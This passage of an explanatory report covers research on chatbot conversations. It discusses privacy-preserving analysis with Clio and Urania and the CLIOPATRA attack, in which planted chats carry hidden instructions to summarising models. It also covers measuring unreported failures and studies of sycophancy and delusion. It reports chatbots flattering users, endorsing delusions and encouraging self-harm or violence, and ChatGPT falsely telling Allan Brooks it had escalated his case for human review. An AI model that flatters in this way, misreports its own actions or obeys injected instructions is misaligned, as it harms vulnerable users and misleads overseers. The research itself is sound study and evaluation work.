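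These terms gave the partners considerable independence, though Anthropic chose groups it already knew and had the final say on what data to share. It withheld a small part of the data, but this leaves a serious gap for anyone studying how a model behaves after a user defeats its safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) summarises the early findings. The SALT Lab found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are patterns within conversations, so a cheerful user may have drawn out the warmth. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results depend on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would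 have taken without AI, which correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers.

Anthropic also gave the cluster descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify someone. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

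### An attack with planted conversations

The Imperial team worked from published results. An attacker might do better by adding conversations to the data beforehand, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

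Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50. The attacker plants 49 chats that mention the known details and contain hidden instructions for the summarising models to include the patient's disease in the cluster's description. If the patient's real chat joins them, the cluster is large enough to be kept, and its description can reveal the disease.

With Claude models running the system, the attack found the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when it found a matching description, gave an answer for 17% of patients and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen models. In a sample of 100,000 chats, with five known symptoms, the cautious attack succeeded for 2% of patients. Across four families of models, Clio's privacy auditor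 passed all 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because it announces a study's dates only afterwards and samples at random from a very large number of conversations. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000. The attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's own chat would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users may already be sending Claude enormous numbers of conversations, and that outside access creates a new group of people who know a study's design in advance. They therefore don't accept that the Imperial audit rules out their attack.

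Anthropic's argument seems the stronger one for a large random sample. It is weaker for a study of a small, predictable group, such as users of one medical app, because the analysis would include a much larger share of their conversations.

Simpler systems can leak without any attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations and had a program describe each cluster of conversations by quoting examples. The descriptions exposed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Dropping clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleting recognisable patterns stopped every leak, but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The deletion rules included patterns written for the planted strings, so they would probably miss more in real data.

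### A mathematical guarantee and its price

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. It adds random noise to the analysis, so the same data could produce many different results. If every result is almost as likely with a particular conversation as without it, a reader can learn very little about whether that conversation was in the data, let alone what it contained.

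Formally, for any set of possible results *E*,

P(*E* with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(*E* without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two runs exchanged. The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.04, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.04. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7.

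*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), built at Google, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries, so instructions planted in a chat cannot reach it.

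The team tested Urania on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how closely its topics matched those from a simplified version of Clio. Each privacy budget in the table is the sum of its parts.

| Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability | Topic match (1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.907 |
| 17 | About 24 million | 0.723 |
| 14 | About 1.2 million | 0.461 |
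| 8 | About 3,000 | 0.271 |
| 5 | About 150 | 0.078 |

Even the strictest setting here gives a weak formal guarantee, and it loses most of the topics, reducing the number of clusters from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300. The guarantee does make attacks that use planted conversations less accurate. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania running on Claude models, with ε at a very loose 25, 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right, down from 100%.

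Strict privacy is more practical with more data, because the noise needed to hide one conversation does not grow with the sample. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They could describe about 800 clusters and estimate how often people asked for things like a new background. But the noise was too large for them to say precisely how the length and wording of requests differed between categories.

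Both studies protect single conversations, but a person may have hundreds. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 4, so including that person's conversations could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 55.

Differential privacy also makes rare failures harder to find. At ε = 0.1, the standard method changes a count by about ten on average. That hardly matters in a cluster of 5,000 conversations, but it would hide a failure that occurred in three. No adjustment can fix this, because differential privacy is designed to hide any single conversation. A company looking for new kinds of misbehaviour still needs a few authorised people, or a closely guarded model, to examine individual cases.

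### What researchers lose when they cannot read the chats

Anthropic's teams refine their questions over weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused this problem.

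These mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can compare a category with its conversations, and they are a particular danger in research on misalignment. If the model is asked what Claude did wrong and has no option to answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every conversation. Clio's instructions also favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

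Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use these clusters to estimate how common a harm is. The published accuracy figures apply only to the subjects of conversations. Anthropic's researchers had not validated questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. Oxford's findings about warmth and mood depend on judgements of this kind, which still need validation. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable".

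The partners also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. Each study drew its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before supporting research that tracks people over time, since a series of conversations reveals more about someone than a single one. Studies of how one person's use changes therefore still depend on chat histories that users donate.

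Anthropic called the pilot slow by the standards of an AI company and "resource intensive". The partnerships began in February 2026, and when the company published its account in August, only the SALT Lab had a full write-up ready. Authorised staff could improve the process by reading a few hundred conversations for each outside question and publishing the share for which the model had answered the question wrongly. Anthropic did something similar when it first tested Clio, comparing 200 conversations with their summaries and judging 96% of the summaries accurate. This check would make each study even slower, but outside researchers would know how far to trust their categories.

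## Labelling conversations and finding failures that users do not report

Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence. To develop these categories, a few researchers usually read conversations until they can describe what goes wrong, then use a model to search the remaining conversations for the same problems.

### From open reading to machine labels

The researchers first read a sample without a list of failures, note whatever seems wrong, and group similar notes into a first list of codes. Searching the logs for likely words is a poor substitute, because an assistant may accept a formatting rule and break it several turns later without either side mentioning it. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested search systems on 40 descriptions of failures in WildChat. A strong model could recognise a matching conversation when given the text, but the search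 systems missed most of the matching conversations. To build the test, Tchuindjo et al. had a small model read all 507,729 conversations.

Each code then needs a written entry. This one is for the failure that the woman using DeepSeek described:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Drops a refusal after repeated pleading |
| Definition | The assistant declines a request, the user repeats it without new information, and the assistant complies |
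| Do not count | The user clears up a misunderstanding, and the assistant changes its answer for that reason |
| Unit | The conversation, counted once however often it happens |
| If in doubt | Choose "unclear" and copy out the passage |

In trial labelling, two or more people separately apply the codebook to the same conversations, compare results and rewrite the entries that caused disagreement. They repeat this with new conversations until the disagreements are few or clearly unavoidable. Trials also reveal cases the codebook did not anticipate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 443 user messages and found five that fitted more than one code, such as a message that praised an answer and then asked for the missing part. They used a fixed order of priority to choose between the codes.

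A model labels the full collection only after this, using the same definitions. People then check a sample of its labels, as Moore and colleagues did in their study of delusions. Pinterest uses models to label posts that may break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review. The company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people before relying on the model, and keeps checking afterwards.

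People who check a model's labels should assign their own before seeing the model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which reviewing a model's suggestions changed the labels people gave. Showing checkers the model's labels first can therefore make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label the same conversations will agree on some of them by luck, especially when nearly all the conversations are fine. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out alongside its rivals, corrects for this:

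κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, two people each label 100 conversations, first for a common failure and then for a rare one.

| | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both see a failure | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first person does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second person does | 5 | 5 |
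| Neither does | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The two labellers each flag 7 in 100 conversations for the rare failure. If they picked those conversations at random, they would still agree on 87% of all conversations (0.07 × 0.07 where both say "failure", plus 0.93 × 0.93 where both say "fine"). Their actual agreement is only slightly higher.

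*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can look too low when one label dominates, and recommends reporting raw agreement as well. That is sensible, but the low kappa here reflects real disagreement. Of the 12 conversations that at least one of the two people flagged, both flagged only 2, so a count of this failure would depend heavily on who did the labelling.

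Many researchers ask for a kappa of at least 0.60 and some for 0.80, though James notes that no threshold is universally accepted. An average over all codes can hide poor agreement on one of them. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, three models' overall agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their agreement on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

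Models can also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.118 between models given identical labelling prompts. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the labels correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that kappa measures consistency, and two labellers can make the same mistake.

### When most alarms are false

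Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain failure, and a judge catches 90% of these failures but wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good conversations. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or 8.3%, would be correct, so counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate about 11 times the true rate.

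A judge that caught every failure would add just 10 real flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false ones, though even then about half the flags would be wrong. For this reason Pinterest writes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. (Its experts find that the posts wrongly flagged are mostly borderline cases, so false alarms are not always a waste of a reader's time.)

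Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct the total. The share of conversations that the judge flags is

flagged rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. Epidemiologists have used this formula for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, taking the two error rates from a hand-labelled sample.

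The method works well for common failures. Suppose a judge flags 30% of 100,000 conversations. In a hand-labelled sample, it catches 180 of 200 failures and wrongly flags 20 of 200 good conversations, so its catch rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The corrected failure rate is (30 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 29%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the hand-labelled sample, so labelling more conversations by machine would barely narrow the interval.

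The same correction is too imprecise for rare failures. If people check 1,000 good conversations and find that the judge flagged 10, the false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With those values, the formula gives a true rate from zero to over 0.6%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require hand-checking about 150,000 conversations, more than the whole collection contains.

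Checking the flags takes much less time. At two minutes each, one person can read all 1,089 in about 36 hours and will find the 90 real failures. To see what the judge missed, the researchers also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If a sample of 1,000 contains no failures, the 3/*n* rule limits the missed failures to about 300, so the true rate lies between about 0.09% and 0.39%. They could narrow this range by testing the judge on known failures, but known failures tend to be obvious, and the judge may do worse on the rest.

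That difficulty affects every correction, because the hand-checked sample has to resemble the data it corrects. The sample also has to be large. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a study with 48 hand-checked cases per condition, too few to give a precise corrected figure. When the researchers allowed for an error of five percentage points in each condition's rate, only one of three differences was sure to keep its direction.

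The hand labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these errors carry over into the corrected rate. The correction can still make a large difference. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 UK police logs, it lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability, though the intervals for the rarer types stayed wide. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

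### The invisible-failures study

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, by Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof, is the largest public attempt to count failures that users don't mention. The first version of the paper analysed 168,563 English conversations from WildChat. In 18% of them, the assistant did not accomplish what the user had asked. In 78% of those failures, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong, such as a correction or complaint.

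To label the conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each one and recorded which of 28 signals it contained, such as a factual error, a repeated request or an annoyed user. Fixed rules then classed a failure as visible if the signals included an open sign of trouble, such as a complaint, and otherwise assigned it to one or more of eight types. For a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had three models record the signals separately, and Claude Opus 4.6 then drew conclusions from them.

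| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant presents something wrong or invented as certain |
| Silent mismatch | It misunderstands the request, or quietly does something else |
| Drift | It answers a related question instead of the one the user asked |
| Death spiral | Requests or replies keep recurring with little change |
| Contradiction unravel | It contradicts itself |
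| Walkaway | The user stops writing without getting what they came for |
| Partial recovery | It puts some of the problem right but doesn't finish the task |
| Mystery failure | The task fails with no other recognisable sign |

In one conversation, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. When the user asked for figures, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. It named Chicago only after the user asked again which city had the most homicides. The user never objected, so this was both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel.

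Other cases depend more on the judge's view of what the user wanted. A teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running a first staff meeting, and the assistant wrote general advice without asking about the subject or age group. The reply was clearly too long, but the general advice may not be a failure, because a teacher who asks for 75 words may be happy with it. Identifying drift, the most common of the eight types, depends especially on this kind of judgement.

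The overall failure rate is therefore the study's least reliable number. Tchuindjo and colleagues flagged errors in only 2.9% of WildChat conversations from 2025, compared with the 18% failure rate that Potts and Sudhof found in older ones. Better models may explain part of the gap, but Tchuindjo and colleagues also used a small, cheap judge model and asked it a different question.

The format of the data explains much of why 78% of failures were invisible. In 63.5% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In the longer chats, the invisible share was 54.7%. If one-message chats and longer ones failed equally often, and every failure in the short ones counted as invisible, the overall invisible share would be about 83%. The 54.7% figure is still large, and it better measures how often users let a failure pass when they had a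 chance to object.

The walkaway label depends on a further inference, that the chatbot failed users who left without getting a good answer. People also leave because they have what they need or because something interrupts them. The label even covered transcripts that seemed to break off mid-reply. However, walkaways made up only about 6% of failures, so removing them all would change the totals little.

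The contents of the sample matter more. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals. Any user can see an unjustified refusal, so excluding these may raise the share of failures that are invisible. While preparing *A paradox of AI fluency*, they also found that 4,335 of 27,000 sampled WildChat conversations used variations on one viral prompt for writing instructions to the image generator Midjourney. All of these conversations date from before October 2024, and they make up about a quarter of the sample from that period. The prompt often produced results that didn't match the request. The conversations in the first study date from April 2023 to May 2024, so this prompt may account for some of the failures counted there too.

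The checks on the machine labels were also weaker than they could have been. Each researcher read 100 transcripts alongside the model's analysis, the arrangement that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. Claude Opus later confirmed 93% of about 1,000 failures, but it reviewed only conversations already labelled as failures, so this check could reveal false alarms but not missed failures. Potts and Sudhof also had two other models label 2,000 of the conversations again from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a similar mix of types, but GPT-5.2 found far more mystery failures, which the researchers attribute to it recording fewer signals.

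Claude Opus also predicted that 94% of the failures it reviewed would persist with a more capable model. In 79% of them, it judged that the assistant had answered instead of asking what the user meant. That is more a habit than a lack of ability, but developers can train habits out of newer models too. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the prediction is one model's assessment, and suggest testing it by applying the same labelling to conversations with more recent models.

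### Why complaints, ratings and departures are poor alarms

Few users press the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers rated 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The researchers then used a model to judge the emotion in each message and found some in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. They first had to stop the model from treating pasted error messages as anger.

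Detecting complaints automatically is error-prone. When Liu, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better.

A complaint does not prove that the model failed. *WildReward* (2026) corrected about 572 cases in which a user had reacted badly to a refusal that was right. Praise can also mislead, since some users thank a model for a harmful reply.

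Complaints also come disproportionately from skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* used a model to sort users by how skilfully they worked with the assistant. The most skilled had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%. Visible failures therefore occurred in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. That is a thirteenfold difference, although failures overall were less than three times as common among the most skilled. Part of this difference is circular, because the model counted questioning the assistant's answers as a sign of skill. But a company that fixed only what users complained about would still mostly be helping its most skilled users, who are best able to deal with failures themselves.

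Departures are an even weaker sign of dissatisfaction. Among the Google developers, the correlation between a user's average mood over four weeks and whether they came back in the next four was only 0.15. Long conversations aren't a clear sign of satisfaction either, since conversations with a negative mood ran to about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones.

Complaints are still a good place to begin open reading because a user has already pointed to the problem, as the one who lost the spreadsheet data did. But to estimate how often failures occur, researchers have to sample conversations at random and read those that ended without a complaint just as carefully.

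## Flattery and the reinforcement of false beliefs in long conversations

User ratings are a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 and had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. A single flattering reply may do little damage, but a chatbot that keeps agreeing over hundreds of messages can help someone build up a false belief. Much of the evidence comes from the chat logs of people who say they were harmed.

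### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

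The update had done well on OpenAI's prepared tests, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, but these were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of that process. According to Futurism, in research with MIT earlier that year, OpenAI had developed and publicly released classifiers that label messages for qualities such as unwavering agreement. The failure was therefore mainly that OpenAI did not heed a warning or run a test it could have run.

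The A/B test was also misleading, and the way OpenAI trained the update suggests why. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives scores for them from several sources, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main score that had held sycophancy in check. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test also relied partly on this kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on it whether or not its replies were good for people.

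OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when users' ratings are good.

### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. In the study of delusions described earlier, Moore and colleagues collected logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised a survey through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants. They excluded non-English logs, files that were hard to process, and logs without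 signs of delusion, which left a final sample of 19.

Nine of the 19 logs involved unfounded scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One person began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character it played. When another showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, it dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress.

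The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes and reduced them to 28 over three rounds of trial labelling. The codes cover flattery, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, harm to oneself or others, and the user's mental health. An LLM judge read each of the 391,562 messages along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the most sensitive codes and a few others.

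The table shows how often the judge applied some of the codes to the chatbot's messages, averaged across users. The last column shows how many of the judge's labels a majority of three human raters confirmed in a test sample.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Labels confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
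| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Some of these rates are much more reliable than others. If raters confirmed the same share of labels in the whole collection as they did in the sample, the rate for claims of sentience would fall only slightly, to about 20%, while the rate for grand significance would fall from 37.5% to about 12%. These corrections are rough because the raters checked few labels for each code. The judge also found codes more often than the human majority did across all codes. In 280 messages drawn at random, ten for each code, the judge found the code in 49 and the human majority found it in 25.

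The paper's introduction gives the share of chatbot messages with some sign of sycophancy as over 80%, while a figure caption gives it as over 70%. Both totals include ordinary encouragement and restating what the user said, which a chatbot can do without saying anything false. The study has no logs from comparable people who came to no harm, so it can't show whether GPT-4o flattered these 19 people more than it flattered others. The endorsement of delusions is better evidence of misalignment, because it is hard to see how a user or developer would approve of it on reflection.

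Attachment and claims of sentience often occurred together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The paper's text says that all 19 users expressed romantic interest, but its recommendations say 15. The detailed results list 15 users with at least five such messages, so the two counts may use different thresholds.

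Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but long conversations could also lead to such messages. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may become attached to it, and a chatbot may be more likely to drop its usual limits late in a conversation.

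### Replies to people in crisis

The judge flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts and 133 for violent ones. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 of the suicidal messages and 82 of the violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, it encouraged or assisted self-harm.

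The chatbot encouraged or assisted violence in 17% of cases according to the text, but in 33.3% according to a figure and a third according to the introduction. The 17% may be an error, because the same figure shows that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

The corrected number would still be uncertain. Researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand, but the judge labeled the chatbot's replies. Raters confirmed only three of ten labels for assisting violence and three of ten for assisting self-harm. The cases also come from very few people, since only two users expressed violent thoughts in five or more messages and only three expressed suicidal thoughts that often. The percentages therefore can't show how chatbots usually respond to people in crisis.

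Single replies are still serious evidence. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

About 12% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. The researchers found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats too, but did not have enough data to compare the two models.

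### Allan Brooks's million-word log

In one case that is public in unusual detail, Allan Brooks came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematical formula and that the future of the world depended on him. Fortune (2025) reports that his conversation with ChatGPT lasted more than 300 hours and that he had no history of mental illness. OpenAI had already withdrawn the sycophantic update at the end of April, so restoring the earlier model had not solved the problem.

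Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build science-fiction weapons and to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws he had supposedly found. Adler also ran the public classifiers on the transcripts. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

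The percentages come from one log and would be more informative alongside results for ordinary long conversations. OpenAI could easily have made that comparison, since it had the tools and the conversations.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he questioned this, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start such a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

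This is a clearer case of misalignment than most flattery, and it resembles ChatGPT's false promises of background work. Someone who believes such a reassurance may never contact the company. Brooks did contact OpenAI, but the first personal reply from its support team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, the team sent general advice about errors and suggested the thumbs-down button. His complaint was detailed and explicit, and he offered full transcripts, but after several emails he had no sign that anyone who could act on it had seen it.

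Brooks let go of his false beliefs with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini may have been the more careful model, but it also hadn't spent weeks agreeing with him. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports a similar explanation from Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic. She said that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course.

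### How often clinicians see such cases

Medical records give some idea of how rare the severe cases are. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two researchers read the matching notes. In 28 patients, or about one in 7,700 of all those who received care, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

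Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. These categories come from a theory that nobody has validated clinically, and the researchers applied them to notes written by other people, without seeing the chats.

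A Danish study found somewhat more. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, 38 of whom appeared to have been harmed by using a chatbot. The harms included delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, or about 0.02% of all patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate.

Both studies probably miss many cases, because a case counts only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. People who never seek treatment don't appear. The rates also describe psychiatric patients, so they don't generalize to all chatbot users.

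OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, puts this at 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues write that their own figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted possible signs of illness in one week, whatever their cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years whose notes linked a chatbot to worse symptoms. (Estimates of how often Claude distorts users' beliefs have yet another denominator, the conversation.)

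None of these figures measures how often chatbots cause psychosis. People who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because they are sleepless or isolated, and *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing. UCSF and Stanford have begun a study of patients' chat logs, which could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first.

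### Tests made from the logs

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later turned the logs into a test for new models. It uses 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people's conversations. For each user message, the tested model sees only the original conversation up to that point and writes its own reply, as in deployment simulation. An LLM judge then labels the reply.

The table gives the share of replies with delusional content or flattery. Each model received conversations that the researchers had chosen because the original chatbot had shown the behaviour being measured.

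| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

The original conversations are an unfair baseline because the researchers picked passages where the model had replied badly. A model's replies vary, so almost any second attempt will look better. GPT-4o itself fell from 86.2% in the original conversations to 50.3% when retested. The drop from 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6% measures OpenAI's progress better, and it is still large. The original replies may also have been worse because ChatGPT had standing instructions and a memory of the user, which the test leaves out. If so, the test understates how often these models misbehave in real use.

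Newer models are not always better. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in 70.0% of replies and expressions of attachment in 53.4%. Among Claude models, the rate of attachment rose from 13.6% for the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% for the larger, newer Opus 4.7. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-397B's written reasoning often justified a harmful reply on the grounds that the conversation was fiction or roleplay, even though the people in these logs had come to believe what they were discussing.

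A model can rarely give bad replies and still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B flattered users the least and produced little delusional content, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of replies in the relevant conversations, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A developer who compared models only on flattery would therefore choose the one that did the least to discourage harm.

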